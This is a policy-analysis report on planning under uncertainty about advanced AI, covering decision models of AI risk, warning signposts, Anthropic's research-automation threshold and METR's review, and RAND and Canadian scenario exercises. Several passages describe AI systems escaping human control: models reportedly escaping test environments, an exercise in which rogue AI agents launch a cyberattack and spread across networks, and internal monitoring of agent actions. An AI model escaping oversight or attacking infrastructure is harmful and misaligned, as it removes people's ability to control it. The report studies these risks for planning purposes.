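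Free programs such as the EMA Workbench can already do the computing, but it is hard to decide what to put in them. Climate researchers could swap one damage estimate for another because every estimate starts from temperature, which people have measured for more than a century. Models of AI risk have no equivalent, since "AI capability" has no agreed unit. The models also need the probability of a catastrophe that nobody has observed. Researchers do have a handful of small theoretical models, three of which could supply parts of a larger one.

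| Model | Decision | How AI causes catastrophe | Important omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | How many years to use an AI that speeds up growth | A constant chance of extinction in each year of use | Safety research |
| Bostrom | How long to delay superintelligence | One risk at launch, which falls as people wait | The interests of future generations |
| Tan | When a state should deploy AGI before its rival | One risk at deployment, which both states share | The value of both states waiting |

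### How long to use a dangerous AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* and brings a chance δ of human extinction in each year of use. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Society should keep using the AI until

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates, and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6 today. It rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them.

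How quickly it rises depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and v is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, with today's consumption set at 1. Jones assumes that AI produces growth of 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. If δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10, so the logarithm has to reach 4, which takes 40 years. By then people are 55 times richer if they have survived, but there is a one-in-three chance that everyone has died. If δ is 2%, then g/δ is 5, which is already less than 6, so society should stop at once.

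The same formula gives the best choice for other values of δ:

| Yearly chance of extinction | Best number of years to use AI | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 65 | 665-fold | 41% |
| 1% | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.25% | 20 | 7-fold | 22% |
| 1.5% | 7 | 2-fold | 10% |
| 1.67% or more | 0 | None | 0% |

The recommended duration drops from 40 years to zero when the yearly risk rises by two-thirds of a percentage point. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures as illustrations and thinks both are within the range of reasonable uncertainty.

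Savage designed his regret rule for this situation. Suppose officials accept Jones's equations with logarithmic utility but cannot agree on whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2%. The next table compares three strategies, with the welfare from stopping now set at 100 and regrets in brackets.

| Strategy | Risk of 1% a year | Risk of 2% a year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 100 (11.7) | 100 (0) | 11.7 |
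| Use AI for 12 years | 106.4 (5.3) | 94.4 (5.6) | **5.6** |
| Use AI for 40 years | 111.7 (0) | 74.9 (25.1) | 25.1 |

Minimax regret selects 12 years, which is not the best choice in either future. If the risk is 2% a year, that choice carries a 21% chance of extinction, and many people would find it absurd to accept that. The problem is less with minimax regret than with logarithmic utility, under which great wealth can make up for a large chance of extinction.

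Jones also uses a utility function with a ceiling, so even infinite consumption produces only limited wellbeing. In the version where the value of life rises linearly with consumption, it is best to use AI for four and a half years at a 1% yearly risk, and the total chance of extinction is 4%. Using it for twelve years would then be worse than stopping at once, even in the safer future. An analyst who varied only the yearly risk would miss this result.

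The shape of the utility function is partly a judgment about values, so evidence about AI can't settle it. Rennels and colleagues had a similar problem with the discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts the later it arrives. They kept it out of their 100 models and tested a second rate separately. An AI analysis could do the same and report one result for each view of what people should value, so officials can see which disagreements are about facts.

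### When to launch

In a second version of his model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the moment society adopts AI. With the ceiling on utility described above, 10% growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, and immediate infinite consumption raises this only to 7.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk with 10% growth rises to 29%. It rises so much because people are then trading one chance of death against another.

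*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) treats longer life as the main benefit of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The model counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the medical assumption. If successful AI extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

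Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls each year the launch is delayed, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes 2% of the remaining risk each year, his assumptions imply launching at once, because waiting loses more lives than it saves. If research removes 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years, and at 90% it is less than two.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress therefore favour an early launch in Bostrom's model. This is awkward for officials who disagree about the rate. Below a certain rate the model favours no delay, although someone who learns that safety research is going badly might expect it to favour a longer one. If the starting risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, however, the model favours never launching.

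He also expects safety research to speed up once the finished system exists and researchers can study it directly. For many settings, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. In a further version, researchers test the system repeatedly during the pause, and a riskier system is more likely to fail each test. The best strategy is a rule for responding to the results instead of a set deployment date. Unlike the fixed climate policies, this rule lets the decision maker learn.

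Bostrom warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. His conclusions also depend heavily on his choice to count only living people. In earlier work he showed that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce extinction risk.

A robustness analysis could include both Jones's and Bostrom's accounts of the danger and switch between them. In Jones's first model, the danger accumulates for as long as people use AI, and waiting does not make it safer. In Bostrom's, the danger comes at launch, and waiting usually reduces it. A strategy of developing AI quickly and then pausing might look good under one account and poor under the other. To compare results across the two, the analyst would first have to put them on one scale, since Jones measures welfare from consumption and Bostrom counts years of life.

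### Why a shared catastrophe may not stop a race

Jones and Bostrom each describe a single decision maker. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states racing to deploy AGI. The prize is worth V, deployment costs I, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it is not safe, each state loses D. The state that deploys second gets a share S of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are:

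- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose the prize is 50, the cost is 1, the chance of safety is even, a catastrophe costs 100 and the loser gets no share of the prize. Deploying first is then worth 25 − 50 − 1 = −26, and coming second is worth −50, so a state that expects its rival to deploy would rather go first. Raising the cost of catastrophe to 1,000 makes both results much worse but leaves the gap between them at 24, because both states suffer the same disaster whoever causes it.

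Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region". A state prefers going first to coming second when the prize is above I/((1 − 2S)π), which is 2 in the example. Deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which is 102. A worse catastrophe raises the second threshold but not the first, so the region grows.

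A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If it believes that its AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, going first adds 10 to its expected payoff by lowering the risk of catastrophe, on top of the better chance of winning the prize. With these beliefs, a state races harder the more it fears catastrophe.

Tan considers two remedies. A regulator could require a deposit that a state forfeits if it deploys AI without a safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice one state's loss from the catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could post this for a global disaster, although smaller deposits would help. Alternatively, states could share the prize, perhaps by treaty. In Tan's example, the loser would need 49.5% of it.

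The model's weak point is that it compares going first only with coming second. Tan defends this by saying the race is already under way, so a state must expect its rival to keep going. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead lets two states each choose between racing and pausing, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium.

### When the rival responds

Adding the option of a joint pause to Tan's example gives four possible results for one of the states. If both states pause, nothing happens and the result is 0. If both race, each has an even chance of being first, so the expected result is −38, the average of −26 and −50.

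| Strategy | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −50 |
| Race | −26 | −38 |

The better choice, pausing or racing, is to match the rival's, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma. An analyst who treats the rival's move as a fixed future would calculate a maximum regret of 12 for pausing and 26 for racing, and would recommend pausing.

This calculation assumes that the rival would make the same move whatever the first state did. If the rival instead copies the first state, pausing leads to 0 and racing to −38, so racing is a much worse mistake than the table suggests. If the rival races when it sees a chance to get ahead and gives up when it sees that it is behind, pausing leads to −50 and racing to −26. With either rival, the analyst's regrets of 12 and 26 each compare two results that are not both possible.

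The climate study does not have this problem, at least in its simple form, because cutting emissions does not change which estimate of the damage from warming is correct. But the pace of AI progress is partly a response to what other people do. Strict limits in one country could make a rival speed up in the hope of winning, or slow down because it no longer fears losing. A column called "fast progress" in the payoff table from the section on regret might therefore describe a different world under strict limits than under waiting.

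Analysts can fix the table by using the rival's possible rules of behaviour, rather than its moves, as the futures, because a rule stays the same whichever strategy the first state chooses.

| Rival's rule | Result of pausing | Result of racing | Regret of pausing | Regret of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pauses | 0 | −26 | 0 | 26 |
| Always races | −50 | −38 | 12 | 0 |
| Copies | 0 | −38 | 0 | 38 |
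| Does the opposite | −50 | −26 | 24 | 0 |

Pausing still has the smaller maximum regret, 24 against 38. If the analysts left out the rival that copies, the figures would be 24 and 26, so they have to decide which rules are plausible, and a real rival could follow any of thousands of rules over several years. The rival may be working out the first state's rule at the same time, in which case neither rule is a fixed fact about the world. Game theorists look for pairs of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone, but this game has more than one such pair, since both states pausing and both states racing qualify.

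A rival can copy a pause only if it can check that the pause is happening, so monitoring matters too. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while both states are far from AGI. Near the end, it could have the opposite effect, because a state that learns its rival is about to win might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan therefore suggests combining monitoring with a treaty to share the prize. A model that treated monitoring as simply good or bad would leave out this possible reversal.

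### Pricing imagined catastrophes

*Dark Speculation* proposes a different way to prepare for catastrophes that nobody has observed. It still uses probabilities, which come from insurance underwriters who price unusual risks. An agency writes a detailed story of one possible AI catastrophe and sends it to a group of underwriters, who estimate how likely the event is in a given period and how much damage it would do. The agency combines their figures with estimates for events that have already happened, publishes the result, and writes the next story.

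The proposal builds on an American programme for terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The request gave the street corner, time of day and wind direction, so insurers could look up which buildings and workers they covered in the area. They could not have done this if the request had mentioned only "a terrorist attack".

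However, the terrorism exercise asked mainly for losses, and the proposal also needs probabilities, which are harder to estimate. In a hypothetical case, underwriters might agree that an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would cost $500 billion but put its chance at anything from 0.02% to 2% a year. The expected loss would then range from $100 million to $10 billion a year, and a better story would do little to narrow that range.

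*Dark Speculation* also recommends keeping the writers separate from the underwriters. People who spend months imagining a disaster may come to think it likely, while underwriters who receive the finished story can judge it sceptically and give it a very low probability. A good story includes a step at which someone could have prevented the disaster, so readers can find useful precautions in it even if nobody trusts the probability.

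The paper's mathematical model shows that an analyst who ignores imagined events will underestimate the total risk. This follows almost directly from the model's assumption that underwriters' loss estimates are correct on average. Underwriters eventually learn from claims whether their estimates for house fires were wrong, but for catastrophes that have never happened, a whole profession could share a mistake that repeating the exercise would not reveal. The process also cannot price a disaster that nobody has thought of.

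Underwriters could still be useful to analysts who use RDM. Their stories could supply futures that existing models leave out, and their probabilities could help at the end, when the choice depends on a break-even figure. If estimates from several independent groups of underwriters all fell on the same side of that figure, officials would have a reason to act on them. If the estimates fell on both sides, officials would know that the underwriters were divided too.

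## Signposts, warning time and planned responses

A government that fixes one launch date for an AI system, or one path of emissions cuts up to 2300, cannot use what it learns along the way. An adaptive strategy combines an action to take now with signposts to watch and responses that planners choose before any signpost appears. Safety Valve, the strategy from RAND's 2003 study of growth and pollution, used the yearly cost of cutting pollution as its signpost and looser policies as its response. Planners choose responses early because officials in a crisis have little time to think and often have reasons to dismiss the alarm as false.

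### Mapping where a policy stops working

In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which they illustrated with water management in the Rhine delta. Planners identify the conditions under which each possible policy would stop meeting its goals, which they call the policy's tipping point. A dyke of a certain height, for example, might protect a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. The tipping point is that sea level, and planners work out separately for each scenario when the sea would reach it. The date might be 2060 if the sea rises quickly and 2100 if it rises slowly.

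Planners then draw a map like that of an underground railway. Each line is a policy and ends at that policy's tipping point. Stations mark where planners can change to another line, and a route across the map is a pathway. Some routes are cheap at first but lead to a line that planners can't leave, as when a town lets people build houses on the only land where it could later put a wider dyke. Planners choose a route, take its first action and do whatever is needed to keep the other routes open.

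In a hypothetical AI version, officials track the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. They judge that voluntary testing will work until systems can do 160-hour tasks, and that compulsory testing will work until they can do 1,280-hour tasks, when only strict limits would be enough. The best systems in this example can now do 20-hour tasks. If that length doubles every four months, voluntary testing will stop working in 12 months and compulsory testing in 24. If it doubles every two months, they will stop working in six and 12 months. Officials who disagree about the pace can still use the same map.

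However, the map's usefulness depends on how accurate its tipping points are. An engineer can calculate how much water a dyke will hold back, but nobody knows at what task length voluntary testing would fail, or whether task length is the right thing to measure. Officials would have to redraw the map as they learned more.

### Comparing the warning with the response

Building a dyke or passing a law takes time, so planners need a signpost well before the tipping point. Dewar and colleagues gave a test for this in their 1993 report on assumption-based planning. They recognised that an organisation can't usually afford to take every useful action at once. For each action, planners estimate how soon the assumption could fail, how well anyone could foresee the failure, and how long the action would take to work. They then apply these rules:

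- If there will be a warning, and it will be longer than the action takes, the action can wait for it.
- If the warning will be shorter than the action takes, leaders should consider acting now.
- If there will be no warning, the action can wait only if it would still help when started after the failure.

Dewar and colleagues wrote the test for shaping actions, but it works equally well for hedging actions. The Army 21 workshop gave them a case for the third rule. New weapons usually pass through visible stages, but the anti-tank weapons in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War came as a surprise. Dewar and colleagues concluded that the risk of another such surprise was a reason to start some hedging immediately.

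When a measure of AI ability doubles at a steady rate, planners can calculate the warning:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(danger level / signpost level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the signpost and the danger level. In the invented example, the danger level is 160 hours, so a signpost at 40 hours gives a ratio of 4, which is two doublings.

| Signpost | Ratio of danger level to signpost | Warning if ability doubles every four months | Warning if it doubles every two months |
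|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 4 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 hours | 16 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 2.5 hours | 64 | 24 months | 12 months |

Suppose it takes six months to pass a law on compulsory testing and hire the testers. The 40-hour signpost gives enough warning at the slower pace but not at the faster one. For enough warning at both, officials need a ratio of 2^(6/2), or 8, which puts the signpost at 20 hours. The best systems in the example have already reached 20 hours, so officials who can't rule out the faster pace should start now. If the law took a year, the signpost would have to be at 2.5 hours. By METR's measurements, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already passed that level in May 2026.

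Officials also lose time before they see the signpost. If testers measure the best systems every three months and take a month to publish, officials may learn up to four months late that AI has passed 40 hours. At the faster pace, this delay uses up all the warning time.

The formula also assumes a steady pace, which may be wrong if AI systems speed up AI research. Suppose the first doubling after the signpost takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. A ratio of 64 then gives about 15 months of warning instead of 24. The doubling times (4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + ...) always add up to less than 20 months, so any danger level is less than 20 months away. Real progress would eventually hit a limit, but planners can't count on that happening before the danger arrives. A signpost at this point would leave too little time for a response that takes two years.

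Some people in the industry expect very little warning. Gladstone AI questioned specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a report in October 2026. The specialists expected full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, to begin within three to 12 months unless governments slowed it, according to iXBT's Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). On that forecast, a government that needs a year to prepare should already have started.

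If officials move the signpost earlier, they will respond to more false alarms and may write rules for the wrong danger. They can sometimes shorten their response time instead. If they draft the law and train the testers in advance, leaving three months of work, a 40-hour signpost gives enough warning at either pace, provided they learn within a month that it has been reached.

### Company thresholds as signposts

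AI companies have their own version of signposts in their safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities, set a threshold for each and describe the precautions the company will take. METR has listed such policies from eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Unlike a government test shortly before release, a company threshold can apply while a model is still used only internally. A threshold is useful as a signpost if people can tell when the company has crossed it, somebody independent can check, and crossing it leads to a response.

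Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI help to double the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before.

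On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the company's future research and the report concerns a single model.

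### How clear the signals were

Anthropic has to make several judgments to apply the doubling signpost, even though it is a number. It compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and that more staff or computing power does not. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

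Anthropic employees' own estimates are a poor guide to the pace. In informal polls in October, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. An earlier claim of a fourfold gain had met similar doubts. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that people were really working about 1.55 times as fast.

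From August 12 to October 29, METR staff studied Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees, to measure how fast its models were improving. They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and very roughly attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

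Both ranges include a threshold of 2, so these data cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed it. The index could exaggerate the change, since it covers tasks that are easy to check and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. It could also understate what comes next if AI takes over more of the research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 forecast based on computing power and now works at METR, read her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

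Google DeepMind reported a quite different result in October, in the safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model. The company had found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research and rated the risk as low for now. It had surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and used an index of 92 tests to measure how quickly its Gemini models improve. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

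The index grew about 30% faster after April, so the finding is weaker evidence of a steady pace than it sounds. A few months of data may be too little to tell a real acceleration of that size from chance. iXBT also reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said around the same time that the company was starting on the path to recursive self-improvement, because Gemini was helping to build the next Gemini. The finding and Brin's statement could both be true, since a model can do a lot of the work without making the whole process much faster. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of the changes.

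One possible signpost in DeepMind's figures is the share of code changes that its staff handed over entirely to AI agents, which rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. At that rate the share doubles about every seven and a half months, and agents would handle half of the changes roughly 15 months after September. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and a share can't keep doubling, but anyone can follow this number if the company continues to publish it.

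### Who could check them

Outsiders can check these signals only as far as the companies let them. Anthropic invited METR to do so, gave it data that few outsiders have seen and let it reach its own conclusions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR accepts donations but no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models. But Anthropic could remove confidential material from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

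Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the deletions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This is a real difficulty, but it does not apply equally to everything. METR could not discuss the forecasts for future models, among other things, and Anthropic had relied on expectations about future models when it decided that it had met the threshold. Readers of Anthropic's filing can't tell which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

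METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had publicly described the acceleration as "less than a factor of 2". METR concluded that this understated the acceleration, because the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

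METR published this on November 5, about 16 weeks after July 15. In the invented example, that delay would use up nearly all the warning from the 40-hour signpost at the faster pace. Benchmark scores also lag, because the research behind the models is already finished by the time the scores show faster progress. Anthropic admitted in its November filings that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Letting expectations count towards the threshold was therefore sensible, but forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than scores.

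A similar problem had come up before the August report. In May, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and said the argument overlooked a substantial acceleration short of full automation. DeepMind also ran its own survey, of 12 people, which raises the same doubts.

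### What the signals led to

Anthropic once promised to halt the training of any model whose abilities crossed a set line until it was sure the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment. It said it would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

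Anthropic said it had hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that these would become industry standards or shape the law, but that this had happened only in part. It also cited the rapid development of AI and the lack of federal consensus on how to regulate it. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The model of two racing states in the section on computer models partly supports this argument, because in it pausing is the better choice only if the rival pauses too.

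Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, argued that specific commitments had been a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that people had relied on the promises and that breaking them makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. He does credit Anthropic with announcing the change openly. He thinks the new policy depends on trust in the company, which can rewrite it at any time, but he still sees some value in the policy's regular risk reports and in the power of senior executives, the board and an oversight trust to veto large advances.

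A company that fixes its response in advance may find that it is the wrong one when the time comes, while a company that leaves the choice open may do nothing. Policy pathways can address both problems. Planners list several acceptable responses and revise the list as they learn, but they must choose one when the signpost is reached. Anthropic could have replaced its commitment to pause with such a list, for example by promising to pause only if named competitors did so too, and otherwise to limit its own use of the model.

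Anthropic's current policy includes plans for the research threshold. The company intends to record critical activity in AI development, use AI to look for threats from employees and AI systems, pursue ambitious security research and test its models' alignment systematically. It presents stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

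Some of this monitoring had started before the threshold. By August about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, and a monitoring system checked every action first, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The monitor blocked roughly one decision in 47,000, and human reviewers received about 50 high-priority cases a week.

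But Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic planned to have its main security and monitoring steps in place by the time it reached the threshold. The threshold was therefore a deadline, and the company needed an earlier signpost for when to start. When it announced that it had met the threshold, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more later. Under the 1993 test, the time a company needs to work out its response counts as part of its response time.

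In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's October filing to mean that it will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The slowdown is a conditional response, and its signpost is what competitors do. For it to work, the companies would have to agree on what counts as slowing down and who checks.

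Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's research AI can do, is a better candidate for an early signpost. The share of measured work in which Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight, rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. If Anthropic had promised to prepare its responses when the share reached 10%, it would have started preparing at least ten weeks before it announced that it had met the threshold. Nobody has shown that 10% is the right level, and it is easy to choose a level in hindsight. Anthropic wants other companies to publish similar figures, but admits that there is no standard method and that using AI to grade work done by AI is risky. An outside reviewer would have to check the grades before anyone relied on them to trigger a response.

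## How national security strategies for advanced AI use these ideas

A company's thresholds cover only its own models, but governments also have to plan for other countries and other companies. Since 2025, researchers at RAND and elsewhere have written scenarios, exercises and strategies to help with this. Several borrow from assumption-based planning or RDM, and some are presented as working in any future. To support that claim, an RDM analyst would score each strategy on several measures in every future. RAND's papers on AGI contain measures, futures and strategies, but mostly in separate publications, and nobody seems to have published the scores.

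### Five problems as a scorecard

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper on the national security problems that AGI might create. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, summarised it for a Senate subcommittee the next month. He asked what the government would do if an AI laboratory announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. The five problems are:

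- A country might suddenly gain a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot strike back.
- AGI might change the balance of power more gradually, in favour of the states that adopt it best.
- People without expertise might get help in making dangerous weapons.
- AI systems might act on their own, beyond human control.
- The race to develop AGI might itself lead to war, even if the competitors are wrong about what AGI can do.

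Mitre suggested using the list to judge the Pentagon's next defence strategy. The five problems could serve as the measures in an RDM analysis, scored separately because a strategy can do well on one and badly on another. In a talk described in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that easing one problem can make another worse. For example, a government that pays its laboratories to work faster may stop a rival from getting a decisive weapon first, but it may also frighten the rival into attacking. Mitre gives no scale for the problems and doesn't say how much instability would be acceptable in exchange for protection against such a weapon.

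In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd also state the main assumption behind RAND's work, that AI able to match or exceed human abilities is technically credible. They argue that planning on the opposite assumption could leave the United States "intellectually bankrupt" when AGI arrives. This is a qualitative regret argument. If AGI never comes, some researchers will have wasted their time, but if it comes and nobody has studied it, the loss could be far greater. That is a good reason to study AGI, but it doesn't show which expensive measures a government should take.

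### Futures without strategies

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, wrote eight scenarios for RAND. They drew on assumption-based planning and revised their drafts after 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former officials. They chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood. The scenarios differ in whether one actor or several develop AGI, and in whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its rivals, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts.

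Pavel and colleagues start with an imagined world, rather than a plan as Dewar does, and list the assumptions that would lead to it. In their Cold War 2 scenario, for example, AGI remains so expensive that only large firms and states can build it, while in the Wild Frontier it becomes cheap. The cost of copying the best system could therefore be a signpost, but they did not define events or thresholds to monitor.

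They also don't compare policy options, but in their conclusion they call investment in American AI leadership "a foundational strategy across multiple favorable scenarios". An RDM analyst would also ask what that leadership does in the unfavourable scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens | Effect of an American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and restrict rivals' access | Helps |
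| Cold War 2 | The United States and China reach rough parity | Neither side keeps a clear lead |
| The Wild Frontier | Cheap AGI spreads to companies, criminals and others | Little, because others soon catch up |
| The Corked Bottle | An accident leads to a treaty that both powers evade | The pursuit of a lead weakens the treaty |
| The New '90s | The US government controls AGI, and rivals are more than a year behind | Helps |
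| Authoritarian Advantage | China gains influence by adopting AGI widely, while the United States struggles with unrest | Little, if the lead is only in research |
| The AGI Coup | Hurried development produces systems that escape human control | Hurrying to stay ahead adds to the danger |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China fears falling permanently behind and considers military action | Provokes the crisis |

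The lead clearly helps in only two scenarios, the two in which AGI strengthens the United States by definition. The strategy is not robust across the team's own eight scenarios, and in one of them it helps bring about a war. The United States could still be right to keep its lead, because the scenarios aren't equally likely and falling behind might make Authoritarian Advantage more likely.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a Canadian exercise that covered more combinations. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held the workshop in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives took part. The organisers combined five possible rates of AI progress up to 2030, two levels of human control, and either one, two or many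 leading developers. They chose five of the resulting 30 futures to study, mostly extreme ones that governments tend to neglect.

Each of the five futures has its own responses. If progress stalls, governments promote the use of AI and strengthen cyber defences. If AI becomes much more capable but stays below human level in some respects, they manage the disruption and coordinate regulation. In the other three futures, several actors, one actor or nobody controls superintelligence. The responses to these rely on international cooperation to prevent war, tyranny and the loss of human control.

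Cass-Beggs and da Mota say that scenarios will be important for testing how robust policies are, but they do not test one scenario's response in another. Promoting AI, the right response to a stall, could be harmful in the second scenario, where people gradually lose their part in decisions because organisations hand over too much to AI. Their recommendations include both encouraging adoption and limiting it in critical areas, without a signpost for when to shift emphasis between them.

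The selection also leaves out 12 of the 30 futures, all those in which AI is hard to control but falls short of superintelligence. The organisers reasoned that less capable systems would be easier to control, but models have already escaped their test environments, and the omitted futures are arguably the closest to what has happened since.

### What people chose in a simulated crisis

Each of RAND's Day After AGI exercises lasts two hours and explores a single future. Participants play members of the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security, and they recommend a response to a crisis that develops over two turns.

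*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, the United States suffers a huge cyberattack, and nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later in the game, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents caused it, for unknown reasons, and are spreading through computer networks worldwide.

Participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they all needed a fast way to identify the attacker. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if the AI agents had spread as far as the scenario described. They wanted the government to have expert teams that could analyse AI models quickly, backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised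 machines, all of which would have to exist before the attack.

The second report, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers six runs of Two Moonshots. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to develop AGI within 12 months, then an American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for help. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried most about the safety of humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. People who believed that the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage also wanted more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

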